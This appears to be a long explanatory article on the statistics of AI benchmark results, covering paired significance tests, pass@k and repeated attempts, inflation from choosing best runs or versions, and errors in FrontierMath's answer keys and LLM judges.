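Most of these intervals overlap, but that is not the right test of whether one system is better than another. The systems all attempted the same problems, so an unusually easy selection would have raised every score, and subtracting one score from another removes most of this effect. A paired comparison does this problem by problem. In Miller's formula, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two systems' solve rates, divided by n. The covariance is positive when the systems tend to do worse on the same problems, as they do on FrontierMath, where Epoch AI found that if one model could solve a problem, another probably could too.

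Problems that both systems solved, or both missed, don't help to show which is better. When each system has had one run, the paired test therefore only requires counting the problems that one solved and the other missed. If the systems are equally good, either is equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems.

Suppose one system wins five such problems and loses none. The chance of five tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%. With six wins and no losses, it is 3.1%. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if equal systems would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A system with no losses therefore needs at least six wins for its lead to be significant. With one loss it needs at least eight, and with two it needs at least ten.

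The total scores don't show which problems each system solved, but they limit the possibilities. If Fable 5 solved 36 problems and Sol 34, Fable 5 might have solved two that Sol missed while Sol solved none that Fable 5 missed, or those numbers might be seven and five. The table below gives the probability that two equally good systems would split the problems only one of them solved at least this unevenly, first for the case most favourable to the leader and then for the least favourable.

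| Comparison | Lead in problems | Most favourable case | Least favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 over Sol | 2 | 50% | 77% |
| Astra over Fable 5 | 4 | 13% | 22% |
| Astra over Sol | 6 | 3% | 7% |
| Fable 5 over Opus 5 | 6 | 3% | 21% |
| Astra over Opus 5 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% |

If two equally good systems differed on just two problems, one would lead 2–0 half the time. Fable 5's lead over Sol is therefore no evidence that it is better at problems of this kind.

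There are also some doubts about the numbers. The count of 36 for Fable 5 is fairly certain, because Epoch AI's own test gave 88%, according to The Decoder, and no other whole number of problems out of 41 rounds to that. OpenAI's table gives Sol 83.0%, but 34 problems would be 82.9%, so OpenAI may have rounded twice or averaged several runs. If OpenAI tested Sol with its own harness and used Epoch AI's result for Fable 5, the two scores are not strictly comparable.

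Astra's four-problem lead over Fable 5 is not significant either, even though it looks large as a percentage. Its lead over Sol is significant only if Sol also missed the one problem that Astra missed, which it probably did. 量子位 reported that Astra solved the last unsolved Tier 4 problem later in September, after OpenAI had published the 97.6%. That was presumably the problem Astra missed at launch, which would make the split between Astra and Sol 6–0.

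These probabilities apply to a single comparison chosen in advance. Among 20 comparisons between equally good systems, on average about one will look significant at the 5% level, or slightly fewer with counts this small. A reader who searches a long table for the most impressive gap should therefore use a stricter threshold than 5%.

Fable 5 missed only five Tier 4 problems, so under the six-problem rule, no system can significantly outperform it on one run each, even with a perfect score. This was already true before Astra was released, though a system could still significantly outperform weaker models, such as Sol.

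### A lead of one problem

GPT-5 Pro's one-problem lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think could not have been significant under this test, because a single coin toss always comes up either heads or tails. When Epoch AI announced the record in October 2025, it said the lead was not statistically significant.

GPT-5 Pro's results show how easily a lead like that could disappear. It was run twice, once in the web app and once with Epoch AI's usual harness. Each run solved six problems, including two that the other missed, for a total of eight different problems.

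The method from the GPT-5 example also works here. The second run added two problems out of 48, so the mean of p(1 − p) is about 0.042, and the standard deviation due to varying answers is about 2.9 points, or 1.4 problems. This estimate is rough because it comes from only two runs, which used different harnesses. Even so, a gap of one problem is smaller than the typical change in GPT-5 Pro's score between runs. A grading fault can have as large an effect. In January 2026, Epoch AI found one that affected earlier scores on a Tier 4 problem.

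### Repeats matter more in comparisons

More runs barely improved the precision of GPT-5's score, but they can make a comparison between models much more precise. Comparing models on the same problems removes much of the variation due to the choice of problems. The remaining variation comes largely from answers that change from run to run, and averaging over more runs can reduce it.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) examined chance variation in scores across hundreds of thousands of pairs of models. It separates "data" noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction" noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. An evaluator ranking two models can therefore often gain more from extra runs than single-model figures would suggest.

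The same work offers a rule of thumb for many tests: the variance of the difference in a paired comparison is roughly the variance of one model's score alone. If the two scores were independent and of similar size, the variance of the difference would be twice that. For Fable 5 on Tier 4, the rule gives a standard error of 5.1 points, slightly more than its 4.9-point lead over Sol. This agrees with the result from counting problems. The rule is less suitable for Astra, whose score is so close to 100% that its variance is very small.

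Miller also calculated how large a difference a test can be expected to detect. One example assumes 198 questions, evenly spread solve rates and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models. With one run of each model, the test would detect a true difference of 13.2 points 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With ten runs of each, the detectable difference falls to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, the detectable difference on a test with 41 problems would be about 29 points with one run of each model and about 17 points with ten. Real differences at the top of Tier 4 are much smaller than either figure.

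A test would need about 970 questions to detect a difference of three points with the same reliability, even if the models' answers didn't vary between attempts at the same question. Miller therefore recommends at least 1,000 questions for new tests. The four tiers of FrontierMath have 338 in total. Research-level problems are expensive to write and check, so the hardest benchmarks will probably continue to have too few questions to detect small differences.

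### The spread on GPQA Diamond

Chance still matters on GPQA Diamond, which has nearly five times as many questions as Tier 4. The average scores of gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80% with different prompts and temperatures, and Epoch AI judged that they did not differ significantly because the test is small. At a score of 77%, one run on the 198 questions has a standard error of 3 points, so two scores six points apart can have overlapping confidence intervals.

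However, the size of the test does not fully settle whether chance explains the range, because every setting used the same 198 questions. The choice of questions affects all the settings alike, so their scores can differ only because the model's answers vary or because the settings themselves have an effect. The expected variation depends on the number of runs behind each average, which Epoch AI did not give. With one run per setting, chance could plausibly produce a range of six points. With 16, the standard deviation due to varying answers would be at most about 0.8 points, and a six-point range would be hard to explain by chance.

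Epoch AI also saw about the same amount of variation when it used a single implementation with the same prompt and temperature. The highest and lowest of a group of scores also lie further apart than two scores picked at random. If one setting gave results with a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of five runs would typically differ by nearly five points. The different prompts and temperatures may therefore have had little effect, though the published figures don't rule out an effect of a point or two.

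Epoch AI notes that evaluators usually average between eight and 32 runs on a test like GPQA Diamond. This helps because the leading scores are now very close. OpenAI reports 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a difference of fewer than two questions. Fable 5, at 92.6%, trails Astra by fewer than seven. If each model were run only once, a lead of that size would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if Astra correctly answered every question that Fable 5 got right. By averaging many runs, an evaluator could establish smaller differences on these 198 questions, but would still know little about whether the same model would lead on 198 new ones.

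### Does a fixed test need a sampling error?

The calculations so far treat a benchmark's problems as a sample. One could reasonably object that nobody drew the 41 problems of Tier 4 at random from a larger collection. They are the whole test, and every system attempts all of them. A teacher who marks an exam does not add a margin of error because the exam could have contained other questions. On this view, the only chance involved in Astra's score of 40 out of 41 is whether it would solve 40 again.

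Miller treats the questions on a test as drawn from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. The test is useful because it measures a skill that extends beyond those questions. If other questions of the same kind would have served equally well, the score should have a margin of error that accounts for which ones were used.

The two views fit different claims. If the claim is that GPT-5 solves 29% of the 290 FrontierMath problems on average, the choice of problems does not matter. The relevant error is the standard deviation of 1.4 points for one run, which averaging over 32 runs reduces to 0.2. If the claim is that GPT-5 can solve 29% of problems of this difficulty, the standard error is 2.7 points for one run, and more runs cannot reduce it below 2.3. Claims about superhuman ability are almost always of this second kind, since hardly any readers take "better than mathematicians"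 to mean better at 41 particular questions.

The objection is right that the problems are not a random sample, but this makes the uncertainty larger. The usual standard error calculation assumes that each problem provides separate evidence, and similar problems provide less. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Counting the 2,500 versions as separate questions gave a standard error of 0.86 points for one of Anthropic's models. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a group almost doubled it, to 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error.

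FrontierMath problems are original and cover many fields, so any grouping is probably much weaker. But if several of the 41 Tier 4 problems depended on similar techniques, a model that had learned those techniques would gain several points at once, and the interval of 87% to 99.6% would be too narrow.

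## Counting the attempts behind a result

A model whose answers vary can have several accurate scores on the same test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported three for one early reasoning model, o1, on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high school students. With one attempt at each question, o1 averaged 74%. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts at each question, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts.

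### Which scores a user could obtain

There are five common ways to turn attempts into a score. A user without the answer key could match the scores from most of them, but not all.

| Score | What it measures | Can a user without the answer key get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | How often a single attempt is right | Yes |
| Average of many runs | The same as pass@1, but more precisely | Yes, on average, from one attempt |
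| Majority vote | How often the most common answer is right | Yes, if the answers are short enough to compare |
| Best-of-n | How often the answer that another model rates highest is right | Yes, with access to that other model |
| Pass@k | How often at least one of k attempts is right | Only with some other way to check answers |

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting for language models. The model works through a question several times, and its most frequent answer becomes the final one. This improves accuracy on problems the model usually gets right, but reduces it on problems where the model usually makes the same mistake.

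Suppose a problem has only one tempting wrong answer. A vote among three attempts is right 78% of the time if the model is right 70% of the time, but only 22% of the time if the model is right 30% of the time. With hundreds of votes, these figures approach 100% and zero. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) points out that the result also depends on how the wrong answers split, since the right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another.

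That may be why voting barely improved o1's score on GPQA Diamond, where each question has only three wrong options. A vote among 64 answers raised the score from 77.3% to 78.0%. Its score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, which could easily be chance.

Pass@k is usually much higher than any score a user could get by voting or by asking another model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested an OpenAI programming model on 164 short problems. It solved 37.7% with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it wrote at least one working program for 77.5%. But when the researchers picked the program to which the model gave the highest average probability for each problem, only 44.5% worked. So 33 of the 40 percentage points gained from the extra attempts depended on what Chen and colleagues call an "oracle", which knows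 the tests in advance.

The gap between producing a right answer and selecting it widens as attempts increase. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had a small Llama 3 model make 10,000 attempts at each of 128 competition-style maths problems. Between 100 attempts and 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. When voting or a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) selected the answer, the best score rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Reward models may have improved since 2024, but voting still cannot pick out an answer that the model rarely gives.

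### How to estimate pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and count the problems solved at least once. But the result depends heavily on luck, and each value of k needs a new experiment. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, and count the successes, c. Their estimate for one problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts in which every attempt failed. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one success.

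Suppose a model solves a problem in 3 of 10 attempts. There are C(10, 2) = 45 pairs of attempts, and in C(7, 2) = 21 of them both attempts fail. Pass@2 is therefore 1 − 21/45, or 53%. The same ten attempts give a pass@1 of 30% and a pass@5 of 92%. Pass@8 is 100%, because only seven attempts failed and any group of eight must include a success.

A common shortcut is to put the measured success rate into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which here gives 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. It is too low on average, because a success rate that is too low by chance reduces the result by more than one that is too high by the same amount raises it.

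The estimate for a whole benchmark is the average of the estimates for its problems. Applying the shortcut to the benchmark's average score instead gives a much larger error. GPT-5 solved 29% of the FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1–3 in one attempt. If it had a 29% chance on each problem, it would solve 50% of them in two attempts and practically all in 32. It actually solved 35% and 46%, because it solved some problems almost every time and others never.

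An estimate is also less reliable when k is close to n. If the two are equal, each problem counts only as solved or unsolved, and one lucky attempt can change the result. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) warns that model rankings become unstable in this situation.

### GPT-5's 32 runs

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times in October 2025 to find out how many of the problems the model could solve. Some evidence from other tests suggested that each doubling of the number of attempts adds about the same number of points to pass@k. If that were always true, a model would solve every problem given enough attempts.

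GPT-5, at medium effort, did not follow that pattern on the 290 private problems:

| Attempts at each problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that trend continued, 64 attempts would add another half point and further doublings would add nothing. Epoch AI's rough guess was that GPT-5 would never get past 50%, though Epoch AI could not rule out that the score would keep rising very slowly without limit.

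As a check, Epoch AI picked ten unsolved problems at random and had GPT-5 try each of them 100 more times. GPT-5 solved none of them, after a total of 132 attempts at each. If its solve rate on one of these problems were above about 2.2%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 132 attempts.

Lower solve rates remain possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time. The model would solve it about once in a thousand attempts, so it would have only a 12% chance of solving it in 132 attempts and would need 709 for an even chance. The ten problems were also probably harder than most of the 156 that GPT-5 missed, because Epoch AI chose them from those that no other model had solved either.

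Epoch AI then added 95 runs of other models and set-ups. The 127 runs together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The runs solved many of the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs added only one that no other run had solved. Even with a generous allowance for further runs, Epoch AI estimated that these models together would solve less than 70%. These percentages are for the old version of FrontierMath, before Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of its problems in June 2026.

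### Reliability and reach

For a user with one FrontierMath-style problem and one attempt, the relevant figure is 29%, as Epoch AI advises. The 46% includes every problem that GPT-5 solved at least once. On those problems, it succeeded in about 63% of its attempts on average, so it often failed at problems it could solve.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model solves it once or on every attempt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes also reporting the share of problems that a model solves with at least a given reliability. In the earlier example, one model always solves the same half of a test, and another has a 50% chance on every problem. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts, the first model still solves 50% and the second solves 99.9%. But if a problem counts only when the model has at least a 90% chance of solving it, the first model scores 50% and the second scores zero.

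The number of attempts can even change which of two models scores higher. In single attempts on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5 averaged 29% and ChatGPT Agent 27%. After 16 attempts, GPT-5 had solved 45% and ChatGPT Agent 49%, perhaps because it can search the web. Training can similarly raise a single model's pass@1 while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. For this reason, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting pass@k for several values of k, from 1 up to 256.

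According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, a score of 13%. It solved eight different problems across the two runs, for a pass@2 score of 17%, but only four of them both times.

Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the Tier 4 problems at least once in ten extra runs at the "xhigh" effort setting. That matches the published score of GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that uses more compute. One run solved a problem that no model had solved before, but the other nine did not, so an evaluator who ran the model only once would probably not have known that it could solve that problem.

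Epoch AI argued that when a model solves a problem even once, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. This seems reasonable, but a later model can also solve more problems than all earlier models combined. In October 2025, all models together had solved nine of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 19%. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 31% on its own. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about training a single model, whose pass@k before training neither predicts nor limits its performance afterwards.

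### How choosing the best run inflates a score

An evaluator can also run a model several times and report only the best run. The result looks like an ordinary pass@1 score, but it is too high. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-5's runs on Tiers 1–3 had a standard deviation of about 1.36 points, so its best of ten would be expected to score about 2.1 points above the model's true average, at 31% instead of 29%.

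The effect is larger on a small test. This table gives the expected inflation for GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3 and for GPT-5 Pro on the original Tier 4, where the standard deviation was roughly 2.9 points:

| Number of runs to choose from | GPT-5 on 290 problems | GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 6.1 |

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k runs solves it, so it can be higher than the score of the best single run. GPT-5's pass@32 is 46%, while the best of 32 runs would be expected to score about 32%.

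Leaderboards can produce the same inflation by reporting only each model's score at its best setting. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from 59 benchmarks into one number for each model. For each benchmark, Epoch takes the model's highest score across all effort settings and providers to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This makes sense when the settings really differ, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness.

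On a test like FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, reporting only the best score across settings would give a model with six equally good settings about 1.7 points over an equal model with only one. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best setting, then rerunning the model at that setting and reporting only the new score.

Developers can also choose among versions of a model. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people compare two answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested at least 27 private versions in early 2025, before it released Llama 4, and Google tested at least ten.

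The researchers tried this by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. The difference was due to chance and within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Some of that second gap may be real, and a company that releases the better version gives users a better model, but its published score will still tend to be too high.

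The top score on a leaderboard tends to be inflated even if each developer submits only one model and runs it once, because the winner is more likely than other entries to have been lucky with the choice of problems. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had tried to fix the same 500 software faults. They repeatedly drew smaller random sets of tasks, ranked the entries on each set, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded its score on all 500. They then scaled this difference down to suit the full test.

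The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated inflation of the top score was 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Some of those seven may have been real improvements, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Xu and colleagues checked their method by ranking the models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. More runs on the same tasks would not remove this kind of inflation.

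### When several attempts are fair

Pass@k is a fair measure when a user can easily check each solution. Someone who wants a proof in Lean can let a model try a hundred times and keep a proof that Lean accepts. The failed attempts matter only because they add to the cost of running the model. Repeated attempts at an Erdős problem are fair for the same reason, within the fixed budget that Epoch AI allows for each.

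Software tests can also check attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults, Brown and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% in one attempt and 56% when allowed 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in one attempt. A programmer who already has good tests could use them to find a working fix among as many as 250 proposals, but without tests there would be no easy way to choose.

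Tests are also sometimes wrong. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same code could pass the tests once and fail them the next time. The more attempts a model has, the more likely it is to pass such a test by luck.

Pass@k is a poor measure for a user who has to trust one answer, and it is worst on multiple-choice tests. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond would give a pass@10 of 94%, since the chance of missing a four-option question ten times in a row is 6%. Guessing rarely works on FrontierMath because its answers are usually large whole numbers or complicated expressions.

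Pass@k also counts correct answers that come from faulty reasoning, though these may be uncommon, at least on easy problems. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to school-level word problems that reached the correct answer and found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

Contest rules limit how many attempts count. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs, and a selection method chose which ones to submit. It scored 213 points, placing it in the 49th percentile. Submitting 50 candidates at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the model scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Describing that result as "gold-medal level" is accurate only if the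 description also mentions the 10,000 submissions.

Human scores need the same care. The combined score of eight human teams on FrontierMath problems is closer to a pass@8 than to a pass@1.

### Attempts, selection rule and cost

A report of a result should state how many attempts the system made at each problem, how the final answer was chosen, and what all the attempts cost, including the failures. Epoch AI's account of GPT-5 covers the first two. It gives the number of runs, the average score for one attempt, and the share of problems solved at least once. It gives the token budget but no price, and OpenAI supplied the credits for the runs.

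Cost matters because attempts differ in price. In another test on SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by the DeepSeek model with single attempts by two stronger models, all in the same harness. They again used the benchmark's tests to determine whether any of the five worked.

| Model | Attempts at each fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
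| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

DeepSeek's five attempts together cost less than a third as much as one attempt by either of the stronger models, so comparing five attempts with one is fairer than it looks. For a user with reliable tests, DeepSeek was the better choice.

One attempt can also involve far more work than another. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that nearly all the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release came from one agent responding to one prompt. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

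OpenAI disclosed that it gave its model about 4,000 problems to produce the 372 groups of results. This is useful because 372 groups would mean something very different if the model had tried only 400 problems. The ratio of the two numbers, about 9%, is not a solve rate, since some of the results are only partial progress and one group may cover several problems.

OpenAI's figure of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use is an average per result. If the model had spent three hours on each of the 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published group. The real total could be higher or lower. An advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that OpenAI disclose its prompts and computing costs, but Engadget reported that the company released neither the prompts nor the computing time for each problem.

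## Checking whether the answer key is right

A score measures agreement with an answer key. If the key is wrong, more runs and better statistics do not help, because every run is graded against the same wrong answers. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed the FrontierMath problems, but in June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of them. All earlier scores come from the uncorrected benchmark, now called version 1.

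### From one error in 20 to two in five

When FrontierMath was new, expert mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI also had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about one problem in 20. It considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The next estimate was several times higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised updated scores after "a thorough human review". Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 42% of the problems had "small but critical errors".

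| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

A third of 350 is about 117, so the final count of 147 faulty problems includes at least about 30 that the May notice did not cover. Either human reviewers found them or the AI-assisted search continued. Epoch AI removed seven of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 but only five of the 128 in the easier tiers, presumably because a research-level question is harder to repair.

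Some accounts make the 42% sound routine. Epoch AI made the ImageNet comparison about the early figure of one in 20, but *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, applies it to the 42%.

Bad luck in sampling probably doesn't explain the early figure. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a sample of 20 would have contained about eight faulty ones. The reviewers probably missed most of the errors, unless the problems Epoch AI added later were much worse.

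Such errors are easy to miss because someone who reads the author's solution can make the same mistake. Solving the problem independently is a better check, but only a few people can solve each problem. AI systems can now attempt every problem many times. When their attempts keep agreeing on an answer that differs from the key, a human reviewer can check that problem for an error.

### Faulty keys, questions and graders

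A wrong answer in the key distorts scores in the most obvious way. The sample problem about the sequence that starts 0, 1, 2, 3 has the answer 9811. If its author had overlooked the condition on the sum of the roots, the key would have listed 1453, and every model that solved the problem correctly would have scored zero on it.

Sometimes the error is in the question rather than the answer key. One of the public problems, PLD1, was misstated until January 2026. Epoch AI found that several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written, 281718171540, which was not the answer its author intended. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes another case, a sample problem on Artin's primitive root conjecture whose author confirmed that one formula made no sense. Both problems were public, so anyone could have noticed the errors.

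Grading can also be wrong. In the same January update, Epoch AI corrected its grading of one Tier 4 problem. It regraded the existing answers and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. A second Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement, so the old answers were useless. Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved it.

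### Scores on both versions

Epoch AI reported that all scores were higher on version 2 and that models ranked similarly. The table below compares the same models on both versions. The middle column shows the version 1 score divided by the share of problems without errors, which is 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 60% for Tier 4. Epoch AI makes the same adjustment when it uses old scores in its Capabilities Index.

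| Model and problems | Version 1 | Version 1, adjusted | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 13% | 21% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2, Tier 4 | 17% | 28% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5, Tier 4 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 92% | 87.7% |

The top two rows are the most reliable. Their version 2 scores come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares the model with its rivals. Epoch AI also published GPT-5 Pro's 13%, before the January regrading added another problem to the model's total. The 17% is for GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting and comes from an Epoch AI chart, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The version 2 score may be for a different setting.

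The figures for the GPT-5.5 models are mostly second-hand. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists the 52.4%, and Digital Applied collected the other three, taking the version 2 scores from the LM Council leaderboard. The Decoder put GPT-5.5 slightly higher on the corrected Tier 4, at about 75%.

The three models rank in the same order on Tier 4 in both versions. For the two older models, the adjusted score is also close to the version 2 score, as expected if the errors were spread evenly over easy and hard problems. GPT-5.5 scored about 13 points higher than the adjustment predicts, a difference of five to six problems. The corrected problems may have been easier for it than the rest, or the difference may be due to changed settings or luck.

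The correction also affects comparisons over time. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on version 1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on version 2, an apparent improvement of 50 points. The adjustment raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score to about 63%, which would make about half of that improvement an effect of the new key. Most of the rise since July 2025 remains, because the adjustment raises the best score at the time only from about 5% to about 8%.

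### Ceilings and hidden differences

Assuming no model ever matches a wrong answer in the key, a perfect mathematician would have scored 57% on version 1 of Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4. A reader who saw scores level off there could easily have concluded that AI systems had reached the limit of their ability.

Wrong keys also narrow the gaps between strong systems' scores. Suppose one system can solve 80% of the sound problems on Tier 4 and another can solve all of them. On version 1 they would score 48% and 60%, so the 20-point gap would shrink to 12. The scores on Tiers 1–3 that OpenAI published in April 2026 show signs of this. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro all scored between 47.6% and 52.4%. A system that could solve every sound problem would have led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than five points.

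Errors in the answer key narrow the score gap between better and weaker systems even more if the weaker ones sometimes repeat the author's mistake, because they then gain a point on a problem where a better system loses one. Enough such problems could even reverse a ranking, although this does not seem to have happened often on FrontierMath.

### The October 2025 estimate again

When Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of Tiers 1–3 was within reach, it allowed for errors in about 10% of the problems. It now puts the error rate at 43%. At that rate, about 165 of the 290 private problems were sound, which is the number the pooled runs had already solved.

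It seems likely that the models had solved most of the sound problems in version 1, and that the apparent limit came largely from errors in the answer key. GPT-5's repeated failures on ten unsolved problems would be unsurprising if most of the ten had wrong keys. The 46% of problems that it solved at least once would be about 81% of the sound ones.

This inference rests on two totals, and it could be wrong because a model can match a wrong key. The model might make the same mistake as the author, or guess a condition that the author forgot to state. Some of Epoch AI's corrections may also have changed a problem's wording but not its answer. If 30 of the 165 solved problems were faulty in one of these ways, about 30 sound problems were still unsolved. Comparing the lists of solved and faulty problems would show whether the inference holds.

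### AI systems as auditors

Using AI systems to find errors in an answer key could bias the benchmark in their favour. A system is most likely to flag an answer that differs from its own. If the answer in the key is right, a careless reviewer might change it to match the system's mistake. The check also misses any error in the key that the system makes too. In both cases AI systems score higher than they should.

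Epoch AI relied on human review to guard against this. In May, it said it would release new scores only after that review, and it called "most" of the flags valid, implying that some were not. In its June announcement, Epoch AI referred only to an audit. It did not state who reviewed the flags, how many the reviewers rejected, or whether they solved the problems independently, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the review was.

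The stable rankings are some evidence that the audit did not favour one developer's models over another's. But the audit could still have favoured AI systems in general, and that bias would matter more when comparing them with people.

Later scores provide a better check. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% on the private Tier 4 problems in a run by Epoch AI, matching all 41 answer keys. Epoch AI had corrected at most 12 of those problems, so at least 29 were unchanged from version 1. On each of those 29, the model reached the answer a mathematician had written down before the audit. The answers are hard to guess, so most of these keys are almost certainly right, though an author and a model can occasionally make the same mistake.

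The answers to the 12 corrected problems are less certain, because AI systems may have influenced them. But even without credit for those 12, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 29 of the others. Epoch AI's results also include a run of GPT-6 Astra at medium effort that scored 97.6%, the same as OpenAI published. Astra therefore missed only one of the 41 problems, so it solved at least 28 of the 29.

As of 17 November 2026, Epoch AI had listed no further corrections to Tier 4.

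### When another model does the marking

FrontierMath uses a script to compare answers, but many benchmarks use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether an answer means the same as the key even if it looks different. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) examined both the problems and the judge of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems.

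A mathematician on the team went through the problems twice. The team edited 647 of them (14.6%) and tagged 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for ordinary grading, mostly because they required a proof or an estimate, or depended on an image. The 14.6% is not comparable with FrontierMath's 42% because it includes formatting repairs and the team did not systematically check the answers.

One problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that was missing from the dataset. GPT-5 asked for the figure, and the benchmark's judge, Omni-Judge, marked this wrong because the key was 23. GPT-5 responded similarly to 28 of the 61 problems that had originally come with an image. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these responses wrong, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model used as a second judge, marked all 28 wrong. On a problem that required an estimate, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points under the contest's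 rules but received no credit.

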